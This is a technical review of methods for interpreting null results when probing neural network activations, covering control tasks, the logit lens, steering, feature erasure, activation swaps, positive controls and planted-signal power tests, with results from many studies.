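Hewitt and Liang's control tasks, which give each word a random tag that stays the same wherever it appears, measure part of this risk. For parts of speech, a linear probe on ELMo scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, and the difference, called selectivity, was 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored only 0.1 points higher on the real task, at 97.3%, but it scored 92.8% on the control, so its selectivity was 4.5 points.

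Choosing a probe by selectivity lowers accuracy more on the harder task of finding which word each word depends on. The simplest probe scored 89.0% with a selectivity of 6.6, and the largest scored 93.9% with a selectivity of 1.9, a difference of almost five points in accuracy. Neither score is a null result, but choosing by selectivity could produce one for a feature that only a flexible probe can read. Weak probes give fewer false positives but more false negatives, and which mistake matters more depends on what the researcher wants to claim.

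Control tasks were built to test claims that a feature is present, and Barez and colleagues still present them in 2026 as a check on high accuracy. Low selectivity is much weaker evidence that a feature is absent, because the score on the control can be high for reasons unrelated to the feature. In their 2020 paper on mutual information, Pimentel and colleagues object that the control is an unnatural task. A word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real sentences but has only one tag in the control, which rewards pure memorisation.

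In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task with random labels, only 19.8 points below its score on real parts of speech. By that measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the study's other experiments suggested that it was the most selective. The study questions the assumption that activations can't encode the answers to a random task, because a vector that identifies a word also carries whatever label the researcher has attached to that word.

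Researchers can guard against false positives without weakening the probe. Li and colleagues also ran their nonlinear Othello probe on an untrained network, where its error stayed at about 25%. The probe couldn't work out the board from just any activations, so its success on the trained model was evidence that the model had learned to encode the board.

Researchers can also report how accuracy changes with the complexity of the probe. Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020), in *Pareto Probing*, show why testing a single level of complexity can mislead. When they allowed only very simple probes, vectors that only identify each word appeared to encode more grammar than BERT, and so did random vectors. A word's identity is the best single clue to its part of speech, and a very simple probe can't use much else. They recommend plotting the best accuracy at each level of complexity. For a null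 result, a curve that stays at the baseline as complexity increases is better evidence than one low score, provided that the more complex probes had enough data.

### Steering and the logit lens

The *logit lens* is about as weak as a probe can be, since it has nothing to train and so can't learn the task itself. A language model uses a normalisation step and a fixed matrix to turn its last layer's vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same step and matrix to an earlier layer's vector, as if the model had stopped there. If the right answer is among the top-scoring tokens, that layer already holds it in the form that the output uses. The logit lens can't detect an answer that the layer holds in any other form.

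*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) compared the logit lens with *steering*, which is adding a vector to a model's activations as it runs to change its output. Nadaf tested six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 12 short tasks, such as naming a country's capital or giving a word's plural. To make a steering vector, Nadaf averaged the activations at the last token of 15 prompts that included worked examples, then subtracted the average for the same 15 questions without examples. Adding this vector to the activations when the prompt had no examples often made the model do the task.

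Nadaf counted each method as successful if its accuracy passed 10%, where the logit lens only had to place the answer among its top ten tokens. Of the 72 pairs of task and model, both methods succeeded on 58, only the logit lens on 3, only steering on 10, and neither on 1. (The boundaries are a little loose. One of the ten pairs had an average steering accuracy of 8.5% and passed only with its best prompt wording, and a separate check in the same paper lists 14 such pairs.)

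Nadaf then trained nonlinear probes, each paired with a control probe trained on shuffled answers. The nonlinear probes recovered the answer in five of the ten pairs. The clearest case was the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B. The logit lens had the right letter in its top ten 8.1% of the time, compared with 91.2% for the nonlinear probe and 34.6% for its control. A null result from the logit lens would have been badly misleading here.

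None of Nadaf's methods recovered the answer in the other five pairs. Nadaf tried the logit lens, a version of it that learns a correction for each layer, and nonlinear probes, but not an ordinary linear probe. Nadaf interprets the result as "a genuine absence of decodable information". These pairs seem at first to be the most extreme examples of features that a model uses and probes miss.

However, successful steering shows only that the model can produce the answer when steered. The probes read activations from unsteered prompts, and in seven of the ten pairs the unsteered model got fewer than 10% of the questions right. The base version of Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, named the right capital 8% of the time without steering and 66.5% of the time with it. The steering vector may specify which task to do, with the model computing the answer only after that. If so, the probes didn't find the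 answer in the unsteered activations because the model hadn't computed it. A fairer test would use only the questions that the model answers correctly without steering.

The logit lens may also have been tested on the wrong token. At the last layer, its scores are the model's own scores for the next token. Yet steering brought Llama's accuracy on capitals to 88% with the best wording, while the logit lens detected the capital at most 7.8% of the time at any layer after steering. Most likely, either the model often wrote something else before the capital, which Nadaf still counted as correct if the answer appeared within the next five tokens, or the logit lens test used a different form of the word.

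Each task had only 60 to 95 distinct inputs, and Nadaf tested the nonlinear probes on inputs they had not seen in training. A probe for capitals had to name cities that mostly hadn't appeared among its training answers. On the base version of Gemma-2-9B, it scored 0%, while the logit lens found the capital 93.3% of the time. Of the 591 probes that fitted their training data well, 426 scored below 10% on new inputs. Nadaf cites this as a reason to distrust high training scores, but it casts equal doubt on the null results.

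The five unexplained pairs look much weaker in this light:

- Three are about the colour of an object. There were only about eight colours, and an answer counted if it was in the top ten, so a probe could succeed by listing every colour. The control probes scored 88–99% on these three pairs, which left the real probes little room to do better.
- One is the first letter of a word in the base version of Llama. The probe scored 33.1% and the control 30.9%, a difference of about three test prompts.
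- One is synonyms in the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B. The logit lens scored 9.1%, just under the threshold, and the nonlinear probe did worse than the logit lens on synonyms in all six models.

Nadaf's table of possible outcomes uses the label "information absent" for cases where steering and the logit lens both fail. This again treats a failed probe as evidence of absence, with a failed intervention added. The only such case was the task of writing a word in capitals, in the base version of Mistral-7B. When Nadaf later ran the nonlinear probe on this case, it scored 25.0% against 17.6% for the control, which passes the paper's own test for decodable information. The margin is only about ten prompts out of 136, so this is weak evidence that the information was present, but the two earlier failures had not shown that it was absent.

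## Testing whether a model uses a feature

Probing reads a model's activations without changing them, so researchers need other experiments to find out whether the model uses a feature. They can study the model's answers, erase the feature from its activations, or replace some activations with ones from another input. They mostly use these methods to check probes that succeeded, and the methods can show less, or something different, after a probe has failed.

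### The model's own answers

The simplest test is to ask the model for the feature. In *FactoryBench*'s probing study, Qwen3-4B's answers were far less accurate than probes on the same test items. When asked whether there was a fault, it output "yes" for every recording, so its accuracy was roughly the share of recordings that showed one.

The question about the type of fault had six lettered options. In an earlier version, the options always came in the same order, and the model's answers seemed to concentrate on two of them. When the researchers shuffled the letters for each item, the errors spread over five of the six types, although the model did slightly worse than guessing. The design of a behavioural test can therefore mislead, just as the design of a probe can. The comparison also favours the probe, which learned from labelled examples. Qwen3-4B had none, so it may have failed partly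 because it couldn't tell what the benchmark counts as a fault.

Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, found a similar gap when models count letters. They gave 12 open models prompts such as "The number of 'i's in 'distribution' is" and took the most probable next token as the answer. The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, and the models' accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Qwen and Gemma base models nearly always answered 1. Yet linear probes at the word's last token recovered the count with over 80% accuracy in most layers. In Qwen2.5-3B, probe accuracy stayed below 80% at the prompt's last token, where the model produces its answer.

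Datta and colleagues conclude that the models compute the right count and then suppress it in their last layers. But their probes had an easier task, because each probe counted one particular letter, while the models had to identify the letter from the prompt. A vector that records a word's spelling might be enough for all these probes to succeed, even if the model hasn't yet counted anything. The number of possible counts also varied between letters, because some letters rarely appear twice in a word, so the 80% and the 33% aren't directly comparable.

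Researchers can also test a model on tasks that require a feature, without asking for the feature itself. BLiMP, a benchmark of English grammar, contains pairs of sentences that differ in a small detail, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence a higher probability. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) compared BLiMP accuracy with scores from three kinds of syntax probe in 32 models of up to 8 billion parameters. The probes were trained to recover the grammatical links between the words of a sentence.

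None of the three probes' scores significantly predicted models' overall performance on BLiMP. The best predictor explained about 5% of the variation, and another explained none. Probe scores significantly predicted performance on only one of 13 grammatical phenomena, the agreement between words like "herself" and the nouns they refer to. Agarwal and colleagues doubt that result because a control probe trained on word meanings also predicted accuracy on one phenomenon, irregular word forms.

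For each sentence pair in four difficult test sets, they also identified the grammatical link that seemed most useful for choosing the right sentence, such as the one between a subject and its verb. In three of the four sets, for most models, the probe's success at finding that link matched the model's success at choosing the right sentence on only 40–60% of pairs. If the two were unrelated and either succeeded half the time, they would match on half the pairs.

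So a low syntax-probe score is a poor reason to expect a model to do badly on grammar. But the study compares better scores with worse ones, and for two of the probes it uses each model's best layer, so it provides little evidence about true null results.

After a null probing result, the model's answers are most informative when they are correct. If the model answers correctly on items designed so that shortcuts fail, it must have computed the feature or something equivalent, so the failed probe doesn't show that it can't compute it. For instance, a model that matches the verb to the nearest noun would get "the keys to the cabinet are" wrong. But asking about the feature directly changes the task, so a correct answer doesn't show that the feature was present on prompts that asked for something else.

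When a probe fails to detect a feature, the model's wrong answers about that feature add little evidence that the model lacks it. A model can answer badly about a feature that a probe decodes accurately, as Qwen3-4B did.

### Erasing a feature

Even right answers don't show which activations the model relied on. To find that out, a researcher has to change the activations and see what happens to the output. One common method deletes the direction that a linear probe found. If w is that direction, scaled to length 1, then

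h′ = h − (h · w)w

and the rest of the network runs on h′ instead of h. Researchers often take a large drop in accuracy on the main task as evidence that the model uses the feature, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't.

Jiang argues in *Refit the Probe* that neither conclusion follows, because deleting a probe's direction usually leaves the feature in place. In small networks trained on three synthetic tasks, Jiang deleted the probe's direction and trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the old one's.

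Jiang explains this with a layer that stores a feature y twice, as h = (y, y). Suppose the probe reads only the first copy. Deleting its direction leaves (0, y), so the old probe fails, but a new one reads y perfectly from the second copy. What happens to the model depends on which copy its later layers read. If they read the first, accuracy on the main task collapses, although y is still available. If they read the second, nothing changes, although the model depends on y completely. (A real logistic regression would probably weight the two copies equally here, and deleting that one direction would remove both. The copies in a real network are unlikely to line up so neatly.)

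*Iterative nullspace projection* deals with the extra copies by repeating the deletion:

1. Train a linear probe for the feature.
2. Delete the direction or directions it uses.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than the baseline.

With (y, y), the second round removes the second copy. The researcher then runs the model with all these directions deleted. Deleting many directions does some damage whatever they encode, so the usual control is to delete the same number of random directions.

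Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) used this procedure in *Amnesic Probing* to test which linguistic features BERT needs. They erased a feature, such as part of speech, and measured how BERT's word predictions changed. They found that probing performance "is not correlated to task importance", so among features that probes can read, a lower score does not show that BERT relies on a feature less.

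Jiang found that deleting one direction can do much less damage than erasing the whole subspace. Two of the tasks were parity, where the network reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd, and composing permutations. Jiang measured what share of its advantage over guessing each network lost. On these two tasks, deleting one direction removed at most 0.049 of that advantage. Erasing the whole subspace removed between 0.78 and 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, while erasing random subspaces of the same size removed at most 0.039.

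Jiang then fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, on parity. Erasing 256 of the 768 directions in a layer removed, on average, 0.71 of Pythia's advantage and 0.89 of Mamba's, compared with 0.024 and 0.013 for random directions. Jiang treats these losses as lower bounds because the erasures were mostly incomplete, with the new probe falling to chance in only 4 of 16 cases across the pretrained runs. The test worked less well on bracket depth, where deleting 256 random directions removed 0.418 of Pythia's advantage.

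In all these tests, the feature was the answer to the main task, which a model has to use if it gets the task right. The tests are therefore a good check on the method, but they don't show how it performs when nobody knows whether the model uses the feature.

### When erasure changes nothing

A second check on the method went badly. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, used inference problems that replace a phrase in a sentence with a broader, narrower or unrelated one, such as "dog" with "animal". By design, the right answer depends on only two features: how the phrases are related, and whether the context reverses the direction of the inference, as "not" does. They erased each feature from the vector that goes into the model's final classifier, then both together, and finally the right answer itself. These are some of the results, in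 percent:

| Model | Erased feature | Probe before | Probe after | Task before | Task after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | Relation between phrases | 80.6 | 40.2 | 79.8 | 79.9 |
| RoBERTa | Context | 87.7 | 41.4 | 79.8 | 79.7 |
| RoBERTa | Both | 64.5 | 20.5 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| RoBERTa | The right answer | 78.1 | 40.6 | 79.8 | 78.2 |
| BERT | The right answer | 42.4 | 42.2 | 49.4 | 49.4 |

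Rozanova and colleagues reject the usual reading, which is that RoBERTa uses neither feature and doesn't use the right answer to produce right answers. They suggest that the vectors store the information redundantly, and that erasing a feature with two or three values removes too few directions to affect performance. One other RoBERTa model, however, did lose 16.5 points when they erased the right answer. The number of values may also distort comparisons between features. They point out that in Elazar and colleagues' experiments on BERT, erasing a feature with more values removed more directions and tended to reduce performance more.

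Redundancy doesn't fully explain the fourth row. Rozanova and colleagues describe the final classifier as linear. If so, a linear function classifies 78.2% of examples correctly from the same vectors on which a new linear probe scores 40.6%. Either the classifier isn't strictly linear, or the last probe missed information that a linear probe could extract. The context probe's result is also suspicious, because its accuracy ended below 50% on a feature with only two values.

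Jiang reports a similar case in a Mamba network trained on parity. Deleting 23 directions from the last layer's activations lowered a new probe's score to 0.514, where chance was 0.5, without hurting the network's performance. Little follows that layer besides a normalisation step and the output layer. If the output layer was linear, as it usually is, the answer must have been almost linearly readable from activations where the probe scored near chance. This suggests that the probe failed to find the feature rather than that the model can do without it, though Jiang doesn't draw this conclusion.

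### Erasure after a null result

Erasure guided by a probe has nothing to remove if the probe is at chance. The last row of the table is close to this case. The probe for BERT scored only 42.4% before erasure, the procedure lowered that by 0.2 points, and BERT's accuracy on the task didn't change. This result can't show that BERT ignored the feature, because the erasure removed almost nothing. Rozanova and colleagues call high probing accuracy "the necessary precondition for doing interventional probing".

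The problem is clearest in the two-bit example. The best logistic regression for whether a and b differ has zero weights, so it gives no direction to delete. Iterative nullspace projection therefore stops before its first step, h′ equals h, and the output stays the same, even if the rest of the network only compares the two bits. A probe trained on a finite sample would give a direction to delete, but that direction would reflect only chance patterns in the sample. In both cases, a researcher might count the unchanged output as a second piece of evidence against the feature, when it is just a result of the probe's failure.

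A nonlinear probe could find this feature, but erasing it is harder. Jiang cites 2022 work by Ravfogel and colleagues in which erasing a feature against one kind of nonlinear probe did not stop another kind from finding it. The researcher could instead erase a, which a linear probe finds easily. The network would then fail to compare the bits, but it would also fail at anything else that needs a, so the test would show that the network uses a, not that it uses this feature.

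Researchers can also choose what to delete without a probe, by measuring how strongly the output responds to each part of the activations. *Decodability is Not Causality* splits one layer of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into 16,384 components with a sparse autoencoder. It ranks the components once by how closely they align with a probe for true statements, and once by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to them. The top 200 in each ranking shared only 22 components. Deleting components that ranked highly in both changed up to 27% of the model's answers. Deleting small sets that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and deleting random ones changed 1%.

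A researcher could still use the sensitivity ranking after a probe fails, but it shows only that a component matters to the output. The researcher would then have to find out whether that component is related to the feature.

### Swapping activations between inputs

An *interchange intervention* replaces part of a model's activations on one input with the activations from the same place on another input. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces it with a network that adds three numbers, x + y + z. Suppose a researcher thinks the network first computes x + y and stores the result at one location. They run the network on (1, 2, 3), which normally outputs 6, but replace the activations at that location with the ones from (4, 5, 6). If they are right, the output should be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the output matches the prediction for every pair of inputs,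 the network uses the activations at that location as the value of x + y.

To do a swap, the researcher needs a hypothesis about what the network computes and the feature's value on each input, but doesn't need to train a probe. A swap can therefore succeed where a probe has failed. For example, suppose the network reads the two bits at one location and a number c at another, and outputs c if the bits match and c + 1 if they differ. With a = 0, b = 0 and c = 5, it outputs 5. With a = 0, b = 1 and c = 2, it outputs 3. Moving the vector that holds the two bits from the second input into the first changes the output to 6, which neither input produces on its own. The network must have taken the comparison from the moved vector and added it to the first input's c, even though no logistic regression could read the comparison from that vector.

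A swap can also show that a model doesn't use a feature that a probe can decode perfectly. Geiger and colleagues construct a small network that takes an input (i, j, k) and outputs i + j + k. Its hidden layer holds three numbers, i + j, i + j + k and k. For (1, 2, 3), these are 3, 6 and 3. Swapping in i + j from (4, 5, 6) changes them to 9, 6 and 3, but the output is still 6. The network therefore doesn't use the stored value of i + j, even though it is decodable and would help in adding the three numbers.

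Iterative nullspace projection would give a different result on the same network. A probe can also recover i + j by subtracting k from i + j + k, so the procedure would continue until it had damaged i + j + k as well, and the output would be wrong. The two results are compatible because erasure tests whether the network can do its task without any linear trace of the feature, while a swap tests whether the network takes the feature from one particular place.

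The gap between decoding and use also appears in a trained model. Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to 88% accuracy on inference problems with several quantifiers, such as "every" and "no". They tested whether it computes the logical relation between the objects of the two sentences, using a million ordered pairs of inputs drawn from 1,000 examples. Probes could read this relation at nearly every location tested, but swaps had the predicted effect at only a few. Swaps worked best in the fourth layer, above the adjective in the first sentence's object, but even there only for a subset of the examples. Because the probes succeeded almost everywhere, the experiment hardly tests whether a swap can succeed where a probe fails.

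Datta and colleagues used swaps, under the name *activation patching*, to study letter counting. They paired prompts that differed in the word, the letter or both, and copied activations from a "clean" prompt into a "corrupted" one. They then measured how far this restored the preference for the clean prompt's answer:

restored = (Δ_patched − Δ_corrupted) / (Δ_clean − Δ_corrupted)

Δ is the model's score for the right count minus its average score for the other likely counts. A value of 1 means the patch completely restored the preference for the right count, 0 means it had no effect, and a negative value means it weakened the preference further.

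From the middle layers onwards, information moved from the word and the letter to later tokens, but no single attention head consistently carried much of it. One head in the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B had a score of around −10% to −15%, which Datta and colleagues take as support for their claim that late layers suppress the right count. However, they used only pairs where the model favoured the right answer on the clean prompt. Qwen2.5-3B nearly always outputs 1, so 1 was probably the right answer in most of those pairs. If so, the patches may mainly show what makes the model output 1 rather than how it counts.

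### What a swap cannot settle

In the two-bit example, the swap changed the output as if it had moved the comparison between the bits. What it actually moved was the bits themselves. The output depends on a and b only through whether they differ, so moving the whole vector gives the same result whether the location holds the comparison or its ingredients. Moving part of the vector can tell these apart. In each row below, the original input has c = 5:

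| Original bits | Other input's bits | What moves | Bits after the swap | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 1 | Both bits | 0, 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Both bits | 1, 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Only a | 1, 0 | 5 | 6 |

In the last row, the bits match within each input, yet the swap changes the output. This couldn't happen if the location held only the result of the comparison, because it would then store the same value for both inputs. The location must hold the values being compared, and the network compares them later. So when a swap succeeds after a linear probe fails, the model may either have already computed the feature in a form the probe can't read or not have computed it yet.

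Partial swaps are harder in a real model, where a and b don't have separate coordinates. The researcher has to search for the right directions, and the result can be misleading. Jiang cites a 2024 finding by Makelov and colleagues that changing selected directions can alter the output as if a feature had changed, when the effect runs through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

A swap can also succeed trivially if it replaces everything the later layers receive, because the output will then be the other input's output, whatever the network computes. Patching a late layer comes close to this. Jiang found that patching a single position in a layer near the end of the 24-layer Mamba model restored 97.5% of the difference between two inputs on parity. This shows little more than that the answer passes through that position before the output. Inputs that differ in one feature usually differ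 in others too, so a researcher needs pairs that match in everything else the output depends on.

An intervention that has no effect is also hard to interpret. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that later parts of a network can partly make up for attention heads that a researcher has removed, to a degree that varies between inputs. A model may also hold a second copy of the feature elsewhere and rely on that one. Interventions can also exaggerate a component's role. Hu and colleagues compare this with research on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region immediately impairs the birds' singing because it also disrupts other circuits, but the birds recover after permanent damage to the same region.

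A swap can reveal a feature only by changing the output, so it can't detect a feature that the model encodes but doesn't use for the task. Suppose the prompt asks only for the value of a. The model may still encode b accurately, or even the comparison between a and b, but swapping in a different b would leave its answer unchanged. If a probe for the comparison performs at chance and a swap has no effect, the model may not use the comparison on these prompts, but it may still encode it in a form that the probe can't read.

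## Study designs that separate encoding from relevance

Erasing and swapping activations can show whether a model uses a feature. Finding out whether the task explains a null result requires comparing networks trained on different tasks, or on none.

Here is an invented example. A researcher fine-tunes a pretrained language model to judge whether film reviews are positive, then probes it for grammatical number, meaning whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. Both are equally common in the test sentences, so guessing gives 50%. The researcher also trains new probes of the same kind, at the same layer and token, on three other networks with the same architecture:

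| Network | Probe accuracy on number (invented) |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on sentiment | 54% |
| Untrained, with random weights | 60% |
| Pretrained, before any fine-tuning | 88% |
| Copy of the pretrained model, fine-tuned to choose between singular and plural verbs | 97% |

The 54% score alone could come from a weak probe, bad labels, a model that never learned to track number, or a model that learned and then lost it. The other three scores help narrow down the cause.

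### Earlier versions of the same network

The probe's 60% accuracy on the untrained network shows that random layers preserve some information about grammatical number, perhaps because English plurals often end in *s*. The probe scores lower on the sentiment model, so number is harder for this probe to read after training than with random weights. The low score therefore can't be explained by the architecture stopping number from reaching the probed layer.

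Trained and untrained weights differ in ways other than what the network has learned, such as their typical size. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) therefore adds random networks that each keep one property of the pretrained weights and randomise everything else. If one of these networks matches the pretrained network's score, the property it kept may be enough to explain that score.

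The pretrained model's 88% is more informative because it shows that the model encoded number before fine-tuning, in a form this probe can read, and that the labels are good enough to train on. The researcher can therefore conclude that fine-tuning on sentiment lowered the probe's accuracy on number at this layer by 34 points.

The comparison doesn't show why probing accuracy for grammatical number fell. The cause may be that sentiment hardly depends on number, but it could also be the length of fine-tuning, as in Mehrafarin and colleagues' experiments. The comparison also doesn't show that the model has lost the information, which may now be easier to read at another layer or in a nonlinear form.

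### A copy that needs the feature

The 97% score comes from a positive control, where the feature should be present and the probe should find it. If the two fine-tuned copies started from the same weights and saw the same sentences for the same number of updates, they differ only in what they learned to predict. The 43-point gap is then good evidence that the task caused the low score.

The sentiment model may still encode number in a form the probe can't read. Training a network to output a verb form encourages it to make number linearly readable near its output, while training it on sentiment does not. The control therefore shows only that the probe can read number in the form the verb task produces, which may be unusually easy to read.

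Jiang's bracket networks are a published version of this design. The main comparison used the third of four layers because the last one feeds the output directly. Nesting depth had eleven possible values and bracket type only two, so Jiang also trained a group of networks on a two-way version of depth. A probe for bracket type scored .560 on these transformers, hardly better than on the ones trained on exact depth. In Mamba networks, which process sequences without attention, the probe scored .548 after training on two-way depth, .503 after exact depth and .804 after bracket type.

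The test data also needed a control. A probe given only the number of brackets of each kind so far, and no activations, predicted the innermost open bracket 75.5% of the time. Counting brackets helps a network predict depth, so a depth-trained network might have scored well without tracking which brackets were open. Jiang tested the networks on sequences matched for these counts and for their last four tokens, where predicting from either gives exactly 50% accuracy.

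A positive control's score also depends on how the training task requires the feature. Jiang also trained transformers to predict the next valid closing bracket. This task is equivalent to the earlier one at the probed positions, but it trains the network at many other positions too. With it, the probe's accuracy at the second layer rose from .728 to .989. Researchers therefore shouldn't treat the control's score as the level any model with the feature would reach.

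In a less tightly matched example, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, compared three versions of the speech model wav2vec2: one with only its original training on audio, one fine-tuned to transcribe speech, and one fine-tuned to identify the speaker. In the later layers, the speaker's identity became harder to decode in the transcription model and easier in the speaker model. Speech sounds stayed decodable in the transcription model but became harder to decode in the speaker model. Because each fine-tuned model kept one feature and weakened the other, a general loss of information can't explain the results. However, both features stayed above the baseline at every layer, so these were partial losses rather than null results.

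### Planting a feature of known strength

A positive control shows that a probe can find a strong feature, but a feature that the task doesn't need may survive only faintly. A researcher can find out how faint a signal the probe would detect by planting one:

1. Give each input a random label z, either +1 or −1, that has nothing to do with its content.
2. Choose a direction v of length 1 and replace each vector h with h + αzv, where α sets the strength of the signal.
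3. Train the probe to predict z, with as many examples as for the real feature.
4. Repeat with new random labels and count how often the score beats the baseline.

The count at α = 0 gives the rate of false alarms. If the original activations are normally distributed along v with standard deviation σ, and nothing else in them predicts that variation, the best possible linear probe has accuracy Φ(α/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A strength of 0.1σ gives 54% and a strength of 1.2σ gives about 88%, so on this scale the sentiment model's signal for number is about a twelfth as strong as the pretrained model's.

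*Routing Probes Can Improve Without New Information* (2026) includes a test of this kind. It asks whether a network's internal routing carries information about uncertainty that its outputs don't already give. These are the results for a linear probe on one image classifier, with the strength of the synthetic signal in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits):

| Strength of planted signal | Detected, out of 200 runs |
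|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.0005 | 14 |
| 0.001 | 32 |
| 0.002 | 86 |
| 0.005 | 191 |
| 0.01 | 200 |

A test's power is the share of real effects it detects, and *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) gives 0.8 as the usual minimum for a reliable test. The linear probe reaches this minimum at 0.005 nats but has a power of only 0.43 at 0.002 nats. None of the 22 real combinations of routing mechanism, network and dataset passed the paper's full screen, but the paper warns that this "does not establish absence". The full screen also required agreement between two scores and across training runs, so it may miss signals that the single test in the table would detect.

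Planting a known signal can also show that a null result is weaker evidence than it seems. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) found no reliable effect for a set of measurements taken from networks during training. When its researchers injected a known signal, they could detect it reliably only at about 7.7 times the level of the real measurements, so the paper makes no claim about weaker signals.

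*SeqMaestro* (2026), which describes a tool for analysing genetic sequences, simulates new labels for real data using five of the data's own features. If the tool can't recover those five, then finding no features with the real labels is weak evidence that none are relevant. The same method would work for probing, with the advantage that it leaves the model's activations unchanged.

These tests apply only to the kind of signal the researcher plants. A linear probe that finds a faint planted direction every time could still miss a feature that the network stores as the XOR of two bits.

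Researchers can also alter a model's activations while it is running. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, did this to eight open models and asked them whether anything in their computation had changed. Their answers distinguished real changes from sham ones with an AUC of about 0.5007, which is roughly chance level. Ferrara used two positive controls to interpret this null result. Linear probes on the same activations detected the changes with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy in the two models tested, so the activations contained the information. A copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, fine-tuned to report such changes, correctly classified all 100 altered runs and all 100 sham runs, using directions that were not in its training. A modest amount of training was enough to produce these reports, so the original Qwen model's failure doesn't show that its architecture can't support them.

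### Breaking the link between the feature and the answer

Even with a good positive control, a correlation between the feature and the main task's answer can distort the score. In natural language inference datasets, for example, sentence pairs with words like "never" and "nobody" are more likely to be contradictions. A probe for these negation words can therefore score well by detecting the model's prediction of contradiction.

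Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) measured this effect in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*. They fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise contradictions using only examples without negation words, so that encoding negation would not help the model with the task. They then trained probes for negation on datasets with different values of κ, the share of examples in which the two labels agree (negation with contradiction, or neither). The probe's accuracy was about 50% at κ = 0.5, where the labels were unrelated, and rose with κ, although the model's training was the same throughout. In another test, where the activations did contain the concept, a probe scored about 94.5% at κ = 0.5.

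If activations encode the main task's answer perfectly but contain no information about the feature, a probe can still predict the feature from the answer and be right a share κ of the time. At κ = 0.9, it would score 90%. The probe on the invented sentiment model could likewise get its 54% without any information about number, if plural subjects were slightly more common in positive reviews, so that κ was 0.54.

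A researcher can keep the main task's answer from helping the probe by using equal numbers of all four combinations, such as 500 test sentences each for singular and positive, singular and negative, plural and positive, and plural and negative. The probe's training data need the same balance. Another solution is to use only examples that share the same answer to the main task.

Kumar and colleagues prove that even when the feature's own part of the activations allows perfect accuracy, a probe that maximises the margin between classes will also use the main task's part if that helps to separate the hardest examples. The probe may then do worse on examples where the usual correlation between the feature and the main task is reversed.

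Their evidence that negation was missing from the model is less secure. They infer its absence from training data that never varied negation, but Ravichander and colleagues found that probes could still detect tense after similar training. The only other evidence is the probe's score of about 50%, which is a null result. This doesn't affect the main finding, because the model was the same at every κ and only the probing data changed.

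### Does the model use its input at all?

To judge whether relevance explains a null result, it helps to know whether the main task depends on the input that contains the feature. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked this in *When Do Cheap Probes Predict Expensive Training?* for language models that write reports on three-dimensional CT scans. After training, they replaced each scan's vectors with either random noise or vectors from another patient's scan.

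The score for naming the right abnormalities fell from 0.42 to 0.20 with noise and 0.28 with the wrong patient. But BLEU-4, which measures how many short phrases a report shares with a reference report, was 0.18 with the wrong patient and 0.19–0.21 with the right one. If a model were judged only by BLEU-4, almost any feature that distinguishes one patient from another would look irrelevant. Relevance therefore depends on both the task and how the researcher scores it.

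This check shows whether a trained model relies on its input, which can differ from whether the task requires that input. Liang and colleagues also asked where organs were in abdominal scans, which a model can answer only from the scan. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.34 with the right scan and 0.34 with the wrong one, where guessing gives 0.33. Yet probes on the same image vectors scored between 0.60 and 0.78 for location, and MedGemma, a medical language model, reached 0.78 with one set of these vectors. Location was relevant and available, but Llama had not learned to use it. If the researchers had run only this check, and only on Llama, they might have concluded that the questions didn't need the scan.

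### What the activations add to a baseline

Researchers often subtract a baseline's score from the probe's score, which can hide a feature. Suppose 1,000 words each have one of two tags. For 900 of them, the word alone determines the tag, while the other 100 require context. A baseline that uses only the words gets about 950 right, including half of the ambiguous ones by chance. If a model's activations encode the tags of only the 100 ambiguous words, a probe on those activations gets about 550 right, including half of the other 900 by chance. The probe scores 40 percentage points below the baseline even though the activations encode the tags that the words alone don't determine.

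Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, solve this by giving the probe both sources at once. If B is the baseline's vector and H the activations, the score is

Perf([B; H]) − Perf([B; 0])

where Perf is the probe's performance and the zeros fill the space that the activations would take. In the example above, the probe with both sources gets all 1,000 words right and the one with only the baseline gets 950, so the activations add 5 points. If Perf is the negative of the cross-entropy, the difference estimates usable information beyond the baseline:

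I_V(H → Z | B) = Ent_V(Z | B) − Ent_V(Z | B, H)

Hewitt and colleagues tested this on parts of speech in ELMo. When they subtracted the baseline, the first layer had 0.20 bits more than the word vectors and the second had 0.16, so the feature seemed to fade. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, which halved the drop. In RoBERTa, the part-of-speech information that faded in the later layers was already in the word vectors. The information the model added from context lasted much deeper into the network. Conditioning did not change the pattern for named entities or sentiment.

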